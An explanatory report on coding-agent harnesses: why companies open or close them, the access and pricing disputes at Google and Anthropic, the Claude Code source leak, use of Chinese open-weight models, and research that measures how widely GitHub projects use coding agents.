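A harness is more useful when other software projects are set up to work with it. Many projects now keep a file called AGENTS.md, with notes for any agent that works on the code. Bolin's team uses theirs to record what an agent would not quickly discover itself, such as how to run the tests and which tests matter most. OpenAI promoted this format, and Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a format is widely adopted, its creator's agent works almost everywhere from the first day, and the creator doesn't have to adapt to a rival's design.

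Competitors may hesitate to build on a format that one company can change at will. In December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic therefore donated AGENTS.md and MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The payments company Block donated goose, an open-source agent. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Bloomberg and Cloudflare as other members at the highest level. In its announcement, the foundation said that MCP was donated to keep it "open, neutral, and community-driven" as it became critical infrastructure.

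The foundation had grown to 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). On 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, bringing its total to ten. Two of the four, Agent Skills and Open Responses, matter directly to harnesses. Agent Skills is the format for packaged instructions, and Open Responses is the interface through which Codex reaches its models. Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI contributed the new projects.

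The wish to spread a format is a good explanation for open standards but a rather poor one for open harnesses. Anthropic released MCP as an open standard while keeping Claude Code closed, and most of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied still adopted MCP. An open harness can help a format spread by giving other developers a working example to copy, but the history of MCP suggests that a format can spread without one.

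### DeepSeek's replaceable parts

DeepSeek has gone further than OpenAI in giving up control. In the harness it released in August 2026, a small core called Cordis only loads and connects the plugins. Changing the agent loop in Codex requires rewriting part of the program, but a DeepSeek Harness user can replace it by editing one line in a settings file. noze's *DeepSeek Harness: plugins, core and capability seams* counts 56 such services in the documentation, 26 of them designed for outsiders to extend.

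i-SCOOP reports that the harness works with a long list of model providers, although DeepSeek launched it alongside the full release of its own DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Programmers noticed at once: within three days the project had 124,089 stars and 12,288 forks. A desktop version for ordinary office work followed on 29 September.

In its brief explanation, DeepSeek writes that it wants to explore "the limits of intelligence" with developers around the world, using infrastructure that others can reuse and recombine, but it does not say what it expects to gain.

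The complement theory may fit DeepSeek even though the company has made it easy to use its free harness without its paid models. A company with low prices can gain when customers can switch easily. DeepSeek charges very little for cached text, so a user who tries several models in the same harness and compares the bills may well choose DeepSeek's. The company also chooses what people see first, and the example on its desktop page shows the harness running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Figures for how much of the harness's traffic goes to DeepSeek's models would largely settle the question. If most users connected a competitor's model and stayed with it, the complement theory would look wrong here.

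Developers may also gain from the plugins other people write for their harnesses. Plugins for DeepSeek Harness add to its value, whichever model the plugin writers use, and would need changes to run elsewhere. They take little effort to write. In DeepSeek's demonstration, a user asks for a timer, and the agent writes, installs and tests the plugin in under six minutes. However, DeepSeek warns that it is still changing the parts of the harness that plugins depend on, which is a risk for people who write them. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness* (2026) suggests that adoption may depend on how stable those parts become.

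### Results that others can repeat

Some harnesses exist mainly so that others can check research results, which is also why scientists publish their methods. Mini-SWE-Agent is the clearest example, because researchers who report a score with it can tell readers exactly what software they used around the model.

DeepSeek Harness has a "minimal mode" for the same use, with only a command line and a file editor. It also keeps a permanent log of everything the model receives, including standing instructions and tool results, and users can search or replay a run from that log. Changing harness settings can multiply a score on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, so a company's claims are easier to believe when it publishes its harness.

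Open code also helps researchers who study harnesses, as Barbaste and colleagues did. But an open harness cannot make an experiment fully repeatable if the model is hosted, because the provider may change or withdraw the model. A laboratory that cared most about repeatable results would also publish the model's weights. For most companies, helping research is probably a welcome side effect rather than the reason for release.

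### OpenClaw, a weekend project

Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw for personal rather than commercial reasons. He calls it "my playground project" and says of its beginnings, "my goal was to have fun and inspire people." Its first commit dates from 25 November 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot.

Lerner and Tirole asked why skilled programmers give their work away and found two kinds of reward. Some come immediately, such as the pleasure of the work or a tool the programmer needs. Others come later, when employers, investors or fellow programmers notice the work. Open-source projects help programmers get noticed because anyone can read the code and see who wrote it.

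Steinberger received the second kind of reward on an unusual scale. By February 2026 OpenClaw had 196,000 stars, and a company that had bought the address ai.com for $70 million advertised a version of it during the Super Bowl. Investors approached him, and he spent a week in San Francisco talking to the major AI laboratories, some of which showed him unreleased research. On 15 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote the same day that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" and that OpenAI would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

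Steinberger says he worked on OpenClaw for fun, which is at least as plausible as a plan to get hired. The later job offer doesn't establish his motive. He had already spent 13 years building a company and writes that he didn't want to build another, though he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge one. He wanted to make an agent that "even my mum can use", and for that he needed access to the newest models. Given his record, he also had less need than most programmers to prove himself.

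His case is also weak evidence of what other contributors can expect, since 600 people had worked on the code and one got a famous job. Some smaller rewards, however, now depend directly on a project's public standing. In February 2026 Anthropic offered six months of its Claude Max plan to maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 stars or a million downloads. OpenAI followed in March with six months of ChatGPT Pro, as Willison recorded. Each plan costs $200 a month, so each offer is worth $1,200.

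Altman presented OpenAI's backing of OpenClaw as support for an open project, but the company also gained a well-known engineer and has an obvious interest in a popular harness that sends users to hosted models. The planned foundation limits what OpenAI can do with this position. Steinberger wants OpenClaw to support "even more models and companies", and he told Heath in March that it would be a "little Switzerland". If OpenClaw began to favour OpenAI's models, that would be a strong sign that the company's commercial interest had outweighed its support for an open project.

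### The case for a closed harness

Claude Code does not fit most of these explanations. It has no open licence, yet Anthropic sells a model with it, other companies can ship it, and MCP has spread across the industry. By early 2026 it accounted for 4% of public commits on GitHub, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*. An open licence is one way to win users and partners, but a company with a strong product can evidently win them without one.

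Lerner and Tirole offer a reason why companies differ, which is that a company is most tempted to publish its code when it is too small to compete in that market or has fallen behind the leader, since it then has little to lose. OpenAI released Codex after Claude Code, and Google and DeepSeek released their harnesses later still. This pattern is suggestive but far from perfect, because GitHub's Copilot CLI also came after Claude Code and is closed.

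In spring 2025, a host of the Latent Space podcast asked members of the Claude Code team why the program was not open source, and they replied that they were looking into it. Boris Cherny, who created the program, then gave the main objection, the work involved. He said that the team was small, that several of its members already maintained open-source projects, and that managing contributions is "a full time job".

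OpenAI's trouble with early contributors supports him. Cherny's team was also rewriting Claude Code from scratch every three or four weeks, so the code that volunteers improved would often have been replaced. But Anthropic could publish the code under an open licence and still decline all outside changes, so the workload is a reason not to run an open project but only a weak reason to withhold the licence.

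Cherny said of Claude Code that "there's nothing that secret in the source," and that anyone determined enough could reconstruct much of it from the program that users install. In his view the "secret sauce" was all in the model, and Claude Code was the thinnest wrapper the team could make. OpenAI staff told Hiner that the harness had become their company's secret sauce. Of the two companies, only OpenAI gives its harness away, even though, at least in public, it values its harness more highly than Anthropic does.

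Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang, who run Anthropic's platform for developers, have since given a reason that concerns the model. They support open standards but think a harness should fit one family of models closely. According to Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, they stay closed only on the choice of which model handles a task. Sottiaux also believes in developing the harness and model together. He told Dev Interrupted that OpenAI can remove parts of its harness as its models improve because it has only its own models to consider, and he sees no conflict between this and an open licence. A close fit between harness and model is a good reason not to promise support for rival models, but OpenAI's example suggests that the harness can still be open.

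A stronger reason to keep code closed is that it normally hides a company's plans from competitors. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that accidentally included a file from which readers could recover the original source. *Inside Claude Code* describes how Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, found it and put the code online, and how programmers soon picked out signs of features that Anthropic had not announced. OpenAI has accepted this exposure with Codex. Bolin told Turing Post that anyone who looks in the Codex repository will find many of the team's experiments with memory.

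## What an open licence does not give: model access and continued service

Providers of hosted models still control prices, terms and access when a harness has an open licence. In spring 2026, Google and Anthropic both used that control in ways that angered people who relied on open harnesses.

### The end of Gemini CLI for consumers

When Google released Gemini CLI in June 2025, anyone with a personal Google account could make 1,000 free requests a day, according to Amplifying's *Gemini CLI* (2026). In less than a year the project gained over 100,000 stars and hundreds of contributors, and merged 6,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). On 19 May 2026, Google (2026) announced that from 18 June Gemini CLI would stop working for free users and for subscribers to its Google AI Pro and Ultra plans. These users could move to a new harness, Antigravity CLI.

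Google said that people now wanted several agents to divide up a job, so its terminal tool had to share a system with its other products. It said it could serve users best by concentrating on a single product. Yet companies with a Standard or Enterprise licence kept Gemini CLI, with new models and updates, and so did anyone who paid for an API key. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI's Short Life and Google's Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) points out that this fits badly with the wish for a single product. The article overstates how far the change spared paying users, since Pro and Ultra subscribers paid too and were not spared. Google may also have wanted to spend less on consumers' model use, but it did not mention cost, and Antigravity CLI also has a free tier.

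Contributors complained instead that Google was moving users from an open program they had improved to a closed one. The Register noted in *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* that the GitHub page for Antigravity CLI had a list of changes, a readme file and an animated demonstration, but no source code. In the online discussion *Gemini CLI will stop working from June 18, 2026*, one commenter reported that a Google employee had said the code might be opened later. Google does not appear to have done so. Terminal Trove's *Antigravity CLI*, which includes test results from 28 October, still lists the program as proprietary. Even if Google published the code, outsiders might not get the whole harness, because Google says part of it runs on Google's servers.

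The Apache 2.0 licence allows all of this, but it stops Google from taking back code it has already released. Dmitry Lyalin, the product manager, said the repository would stay under the same licence.

Gemini CLI therefore remained usable, but on less generous terms. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* tested it in October with a free API key, and a single task used up the day's allowance for Google's Flash model. Amplifying puts the average cost with a paid key at $1.60 per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, the $19.99 monthly price of Google AI Pro would buy about 12 tasks.

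### Anthropic and third-party harnesses

Anthropic's dispute concerned OpenClaw, a harness that someone else had written. In early 2026 many people ran it with Claude models by signing in with a Claude subscription, which cost $20 to $200 a month, instead of paying for each token. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked some ways of doing this in January and in February changed its terms to forbid it. From 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered OpenClaw, and Anthropic said it would extend the rule to all third-party harnesses.

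OpenClaw's users could still use Claude, but they had to pay by the token, with an API key or by buying "extra usage". Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee. It said in *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) that the credit was to celebrate the launch of its usage bundles.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that Anthropic had limited capacity and had to give priority to customers of its own products and API. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," he said, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. A person using a chat window stops to read and think, whereas OpenClaw can run day and night. Cherny also gave a technical reason, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). Anthropic designs Claude Code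 to make the most of prompt caching, but third-party harnesses often used it poorly, so the same work took more computing.

Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier, and the investor Dave Morin asked Anthropic to reconsider, but said they got only a week's delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) quotes Steinberger, who accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and said "then they lock out open source".

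Both sides had a commercial interest in their version. The capacity shortage is believable, but it mainly justifies limiting how much each subscriber uses, which Anthropic already did. A ban on other harnesses also affects someone who uses OpenClaw for ten minutes a day and costs Anthropic less than a busy Claude Code user. The caching argument is a better reason to treat harnesses differently, though it would justify excluding only those that cache badly.

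In mid-May Anthropic changed course, announcing that from 15 June each subscriber would get a separate monthly credit for third-party agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. Agents would use this credit at full token prices, and any unused credit would expire. The programmer Theo Browne told users of several outside tools that the change would cut their available usage by a factor of 25. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, published a guide to the new rules for its users.

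The rules never took effect. On 15 June Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) announced a pause and said that, "for now", third-party apps would still draw on the ordinary subscription limits. Subscribers were back roughly where they had been in March, but Anthropic had announced three different policies in just over ten weeks. A developer who relied on any one of them would have had to redo their plans. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans, but third-party apps still drew on the subscription limits.

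### A heavy user's monthly bill

Suppose a programmer gives an agent 20 jobs a day for 22 days a month, or 440 jobs a month, each like the 50-call job described earlier. Each job sends the model 108,000 new tokens and 2,842,000 repeated ones. Suppose also that the model produces 500 tokens per call, or 25,000 per job.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists three relevant prices for Claude Opus 5.5. A million tokens cost $5 when they first go into the cache, $0.20 when the model reads them from the cache again, and $20 when the model produces them. One job therefore costs:

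- **New text:** 0.108 million × $5 = $0.54
- **Repeated text:** 2.842 million × $0.20 = $0.57
- **Output:** 0.025 million × $20 = $0.50

The total is $1.61 per job, or $708 a month. The table gives the same calculation for a cheaper and a more expensive model. Prices for the more expensive model come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, with Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge for writing to the cache. The last column shows the bill without caching.

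| Model | One job | 440 jobs | 440 jobs without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.09 | $479 | $2,706 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.61 | $708 | $5,412 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.65 | $1,165 | $10,824 |

Under a flat fee, the same programmer would pay $100 for the Max plan or $200 for Ultra, at the late-October prices given in EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). This assumes that the plan's limits allow 440 jobs, which the programmer cannot check in advance because Anthropic does not give the limits in tokens. It says only that the weekly limit is five times that of the cheaper Pro plan for Max and ten times for Ultra.

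At token prices, $200 buys about 124 jobs with Opus 5.5, or between five and six per working day. Someone who needs fewer would spend less paying by the token than subscribing to Ultra.

The programmer in the example spends about $32 a day at token prices, which is high but realistic. Anthropic reports that businesses using Claude Code spend an average of $13 per developer per active day, and that 90% of users stay below $30. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who relied on OpenClaw daily put the cost after the April change at $25 to $50 a day. The Next Web gives a much higher figure of $1,000 to $5,000 for an agent that runs all day, but doesn't explain how it was calculated.

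The last column supports Cherny's technical argument. With Opus 5.5, a harness that never used the cache would cost more than seven times as much to run for the same work. Prices only roughly reflect Anthropic's own costs, and few harnesses would be that wasteful, but under a flat fee Anthropic would have to absorb the difference.

Either kind of price can change. In *What is the Max plan?*, Anthropic reserves the right to change its prices and plans at its discretion and does not promise uninterrupted service. Prices can also fall. Fable 5.2, released in November, costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1.

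### What competitors gained from Claude Code's source

An accident exposed Claude Code's source four days before the April change. Heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) puts the exposed code at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. Anthropic quickly replaced the release, but a copy was already on GitHub, where a Python rewrite later took its place.

The leak is a useful test of how much a company gains by keeping its harness secret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, warned that competitors could study how Claude Code worked and improve their own products. Security researcher Roy Paz told her that the files contained further evidence of an unreleased model, and that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help attackers get around its safeguards. The leak did not include any Claude model's weights.

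Competitors could certainly learn about Anthropic's plans, but it is less clear that the code helped them build better agents. They were already copying one another's features. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code did about as well as the far smaller Mini-SWE-Agent, so a competitor that copied all 512,000 lines might have gained little in coding ability. The competitor could have learned more about features that benchmarks barely measure, such as permissions and the coordination of several agents.

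The leak also did not weaken Anthropic's control over its models. Someone with a complete copy of Claude Code still needed an account to run Claude, and Anthropic could change the terms for OpenClaw's users the same week. An earlier leak, in February 2025, had exposed the code of the first version, and Claude Code later became one of the most widely used coding agents.

The leak is an imperfect test because Anthropic kept its copyright in the code. A large company that put the leaked code in a product would have risked a lawsuit. An open licence would have removed that protection, so Anthropic might lose more by publishing the code under one than it did from the leak.

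### Switching, forking and running the model yourself

A user who dislikes a provider's new terms can connect the harness to another provider's model. This is fairly easy with OpenClaw, which works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Axios's *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes how OpenAI used the May announcement to attract Anthropic's heaviest users to Codex. Anthropic gave no reason for pausing its plan a month later, but the risk of losing these customers may have contributed.

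Switching is harder when the harness accepts few models. Gemini CLI has no built-in way to use models other than Google's. Antigravity 2, the desktop version of its replacement, also offers versions of Claude and GPT, but CBINEWS's *上手Antigravity 2* (2026) found no way to connect a model that users host themselves. A new provider can also change its terms, as the old one did. Being able to leave gives users some bargaining power, but they still depend on a hosted model.

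An open licence lets programmers fork a harness and add the model connection they need, as Alibaba did when it turned Gemini CLI into Qwen Code. A fork can also keep a harness going after its original developer loses interest, provided somebody fixes its faults and keeps up with changes in the models. But a fork can't restore a withdrawn service, such as the 1,000 free requests a day that came with Gemini CLI.

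An open-weight model removes the dependence on a model provider more completely, because nobody can switch off the downloaded weights or raise the price of using them. A company can run them on its own machines or rent computers from competing suppliers. But it then needs people to maintain the system and loses the safeguards that a hosted model's provider applies.

A system built around a particular model may be hard to move to another. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one open-weight model built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash could keep using the old model in the meantime, whereas Gemini CLI's users had 30 days between Google's announcement and the end of their service.

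### Chinese models in American companies

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so American companies that don't want to depend on a hosted model often end up using a Chinese one. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on this, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists five findings:

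- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- They choose these models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on price and performance.
- Much of the models' apparent progress rests on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models.
- China is deliberately using open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it, and its developers have begun to charge some users.
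- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 families of Chinese models it has deployed. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the House report it reviewed.

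The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The chairmen think AI models could be even harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. The chairmen are probably right that the models will be difficult to trace. How long it would take to replace them is less certain, since DoorDash's estimate of six months for one model is much shorter than the years the network programme took.

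The committees also accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The model itself may still have hidden flaws. Later models could become harder to obtain because of new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and because of restrictions on overseas access that Beijing has reportedly considered. These changes would matter less to a company satisfied with the copy it already has.

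None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). In August, after the committees asked DoorDash for information, Chinese industry experts had told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the request was politically motivated and that such actions would raise costs for American businesses and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). These experts have an interest in the success of Chinese models, but the committees' own second finding supports their point about cost.

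The chairmen want a national effort to develop American open-weight models that companies can download and adapt. Until good ones exist, a company that gives up its Chinese models will probably have to pay more, accept a weaker model, or go back to a hosted model whose provider can change the terms.

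## How many projects use coding agents, and how this is counted

Programmers who use coding agents often leave signs of them in the code they publish, and researchers use these signs to estimate how many projects have adopted agents. In spring 2026, one team found signs of agents in 72% of a large sample of new GitHub projects and in 26% of older ones. In a count of all public commits that spring, about 5% were credited to AI tools. This figure can be much lower because a project counts as using agents after a single sign, whereas the share of commits credited to them depends on how much of the work they do.

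### The traces that agents leave

Suppose a bakery owner keeps her website in a public repository and uses Claude Code to maintain it. She may save instructions for the agent in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads at the start of each job. To keep that file private, she can name it in .gitignore, a list of files to leave out of the repository. That list is public, so anyone can still see that she has such a file. When Claude Code makes a commit, it adds a line naming Claude as co-author, unless she has turned this off. If she switches to Codex, its changes may arrive as a pull request from a branch (a separate line of work) whose name begins with "codex/".

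| Trace | Example | What a search for it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and settings files | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, a folder called .cursor | People who write no such files or store them elsewhere |
| Ignored-file list | CLAUDE.md named in .gitignore | People who keep the file outside the project and so have no need to list it |
| Commit authorship | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | Agents that don't sign, and people who turn signing off or make the commits themselves |
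| Pull requests | A "codex/" branch, a "codex" label, an agent's own account | Work that goes straight into the project, or that a person submits without a label |

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalogued these traces in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. By February 2026 they had 196 search rules covering 63 agents. They left out some obvious rules, such as searching for files called CONVENTIONS.md. Aider users may put instructions in a file with that name, but many projects use it for notes to human programmers.

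False alarms are rare. The team checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found eight commits and one pull request that its rules had wrongly flagged. A few per cent of the files and commits were borderline, such as files about using an agent to review code rather than write it.

Failing to detect agents is a much bigger problem. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had no trace in their commits. Codex does not sign its commits, and one developer had set up an automatic process to remove the labels from Codex's pull requests. Software updates can also change the count. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code editor VS Code changed its default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A programmer who never touched the setting could therefore appear to start or stop using Copilot.

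Some projects forbid agents from crediting AI in commit messages. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examines the instruction files of about 6,000 popular projects. Among those with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited this credit, and about half as many required it.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without a signature. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the signatures and trained several detectors on what was left. The message describing each commit was the most useful clue. A typical message from Claude Code was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector scored the agent's higher 86% of the time.

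Only about 6% of the commits carried an agent's signature, so even a modest false-alarm rate among the other 94% produced more false alarms than correct detections. Of every 100 commits that the best detector flagged, about 33 were known agent commits. Some of the other 67 may have been unsigned agent work, which the researchers had no way to label.

Asking contributors doesn't always settle whether they used a coding agent. Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of a media player rejected a pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only to complete lines of code while typing, and the commits had no signature to support either account.

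### New projects and older ones

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for all four kinds of trace in 128,018 GitHub projects. They drew the sample in August 2025, leaving out forks and keeping only recently active projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars. In an early run in October 2025, they estimated adoption at 15% to 19%. By 21 February 2026 at least 22.2% of the projects had a trace, and by early April 26.5% did. Growth was especially fast from the start of 2026, soon after the release of several stronger models.

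The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, applied the same search and minimum sizes to 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025. The paper gives the download date for the project list as "04/04/2025", which must be a misprint for 4 April 2026 because none of the projects existed on the earlier date.

The first estimate is a simple count. Of the 12,794 new projects, 6,169 contained agent files and another 1,511 only named such files in their ignored-file lists, for a subtotal of 7,680. A further 1,510 had no trace of agent files, but their commits or pull requests showed an agent's work. The total is 9,190 projects, or 71.8%.

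The higher estimate allows for projects in which agents left no trace at all. Robbes and colleagues started with the 7,680 projects that had file traces and asked how many of them the commit search would also have found. The answer was 5,624, or 73.2%. They then assumed that the commit search catches the same share of agent users among the 5,114 projects without file traces. On that assumption, the 1,510 it found there are 73.2% of the real number:

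1,510 ÷ 0.732 ≈ 2,062

Adding these to the 7,680 gives about 9,742 projects, or 76.2%. The table shows the same calculation for the older projects, using the April data.

| | New projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the sample | 12,794 | 127,670 |
| Agent files, present or on the ignored-file list | 7,680 | 18,768 |
| Agent commits or pull requests only | 1,510 | 15,015 |
| Any trace | 9,190 (71.8%) | 33,783 (26.5%) |
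| Including an estimate of missed projects | about 9,742 (76.2%) | about 41,990 (32.9%) |

The higher estimate rests on an assumption that could make it too low or too high. People who publish no agent files may care more about privacy and be more likely to turn off signatures too, which would make the real number even higher. But some projects with an agent file may have tried an agent once and dropped it. The commit search would then have missed fewer real users than assumed, making the estimate too high.

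The minimum sizes may also inflate the figure for new projects. An agent helps a project reach 100 commits quickly, and these projects had at most seven months to do it. Suppose half of 1,000 new projects use agents, and 60% of those reach the minimum in time, compared with 20% of the rest. The sample would then contain 300 projects with agents and 100 without, giving an adoption rate of 75% when the true rate was 50%.

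Robbes and colleagues mention this possibility, and their data offer some support for it. About 72% of the youngest projects had file traces, compared with 44% of those around six months old. A project that passes 100 commits within a few weeks has probably had help from an agent. But agents also became more popular over those months, which would produce the same pattern.

The new projects are also unusual in that many of those using agents are themselves AI tools, with topic labels such as "ai-agents" and "claude-code". One developer created 110 of the repositories with traces, more than Microsoft did. The 72% therefore applies only to new public projects that grew fast and attracted at least a little notice. It doesn't measure the share of programmers who use agents, or the share of all new software made with them.

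Among new projects with agent files, however, 41% had detectable agent involvement in more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects. Actual agent use is probably higher. The median commit that the researchers classed as human added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people had begun to write so much more at a time, and think agents wrote many of these commits without signing them.

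### Why other studies give lower figures

A project that uses a coding agent may use it very little. Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 pull requests from Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 repositories between May and July 2025. The average was nearly 11 per repository, but the typical repository had only one or two, because a few very active projects accounted for much of the total. Only 25 projects had more than 36 agent pull requests per person involved, which is roughly a programmer's output over three months by one industry benchmark.

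Raida's study included only repositories with at least one agent pull request, so it measures how intensively projects used agents and cannot show what share of projects used them. It also covers an early period and misses a good deal of activity. Claude Code's normal workflow did not include pull requests until the end of September 2025, as Robbes and colleagues point out, so most of its work that summer would not have appeared.

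Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, estimate that 21.7% of 116,211 repositories contained certain team documents. All of these repositories had received agent pull requests by July 2025, so the figure is not an adoption rate comparable to the 72%. The estimate comes from a sample of 5,435 repositories copied in August 2026. The researchers call the documents a "methodological harness", which is different from the program that runs a model. The documents include instructions for agents, records of design decisions and specifications, as well as pull request templates and lists of who is responsible for which files, both of which teams used long before agents existed.

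Only 16.2% of the repositories had instruction files for agents. Agents had worked in all the repositories, so a search for these files alone would have missed about five out of six. This is a good reason to search commits and pull requests as well, as Robbes and colleagues did. Most of the repositories were very small. About 81% had no stars, and nearly half had received only one agent pull request, so many were probably personal experiments that never needed written instructions. Robbes and colleagues excluded such repositories from their samples by requiring at least 10 stars.

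Zarzycki examined all 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars in thirteen programming languages on 16 October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. The share ranged from 41% for TypeScript, which is common in web development, to 13% for C, which is common in operating systems and device software.

Zarzycki's 26.3% is most comparable to the 12.3% of older projects in which Robbes and colleagues found agent files. Their 26.5% for older projects in April is closer to Zarzycki's figure, but it also counted ignored files, commits and pull requests. Zarzycki's figure is higher than the 12.3% partly because it comes six months later and partly because it covers more popular projects. Nobody has separated the two effects.

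Another way to count agent use is to look for projects that run an agent automatically, for instance to review each new pull request. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in more than 6,000 of over 196,000 repositories, or about 3%. It also found that projects often removed the automation later. This count would miss a project whose programmers only run agents by hand, even if they do so all day.

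The percentage of commits signed by coding agents is low because most commits come from projects where people still do most of the visible work. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code signed 180,000 of the 27.7 million public commits on GitHub in the week of 29 September 2025, or 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it signed 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%, and all AI tools together signed about 5%. A project with 1,000 commits, one of them signed by Claude, counts as using an agent in a survey of projects but adds almost nothing to the percentage of commits.

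Agents account for a larger share of pull requests, but estimates vary widely. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found agent markers on 32.5% of sampled public pull requests in data up to 27 September. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found them on 21% of 1,805 pull requests in early November, and its December update (2026) found them on 17.8% of 1,990. Chance would rarely shift the result from a sample of nearly 2,000 by more than about three points, and the real share is unlikely to have fallen by almost half in two months. Amplifying samples the most recent pull requests, so the result probably depends on which projects are busy at that moment. These figures suggest that agents openly take part in between a sixth and a third of public pull requests, but they don't show a trend.

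All these studies cover public code. Robbes and colleagues suspect that companies use agents more than open-source projects do, because an employer can pay for the model while volunteers often have to pay for it themselves. Private repositories leave no public traces that researchers could use to check this.

### Which agents people use

In the catalogue that Robbes and colleagues published in January 2026, Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot made up more than 80% of detected adoption. Codex has an open harness, while Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI are closed.

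In February, Robbes and colleagues counted 42,060 pairings of a project with a coding agent. They counted pairings because a third of the projects that used agents used more than one. Claude and Copilot made up over half of the pairings. Dozens of agents now read AGENTS.md, the file that once identified Codex, so the researchers could only estimate very roughly that 6,000 projects used Codex, which would be about 14% of the pairings.

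By April, Claude Code, a closed agent, had become the most common agent in both older and new projects. It was slightly more common than Copilot in older projects and three times as common in new ones. Codex was probably second in new projects, far behind Claude Code. Open harnesses may be more common than these figures suggest, because Pi and OpenCode may leave their commits unsigned. OpenCode was also relatively more common in new projects than in older ones.

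Claude Code's lead looks even larger in counts of output. Amplifying (2026) attributed 136.1 million commits and pull requests to known agents by 28 August, 77% of them to Claude Code. By 1 December the total had reached 225.8 million and Claude Code's share had risen to 83%. These percentages do not measure market share, because Replit's agent saves a commit after every prompt, while the tracker counts Codex by pull requests, each of which can contain many commits.

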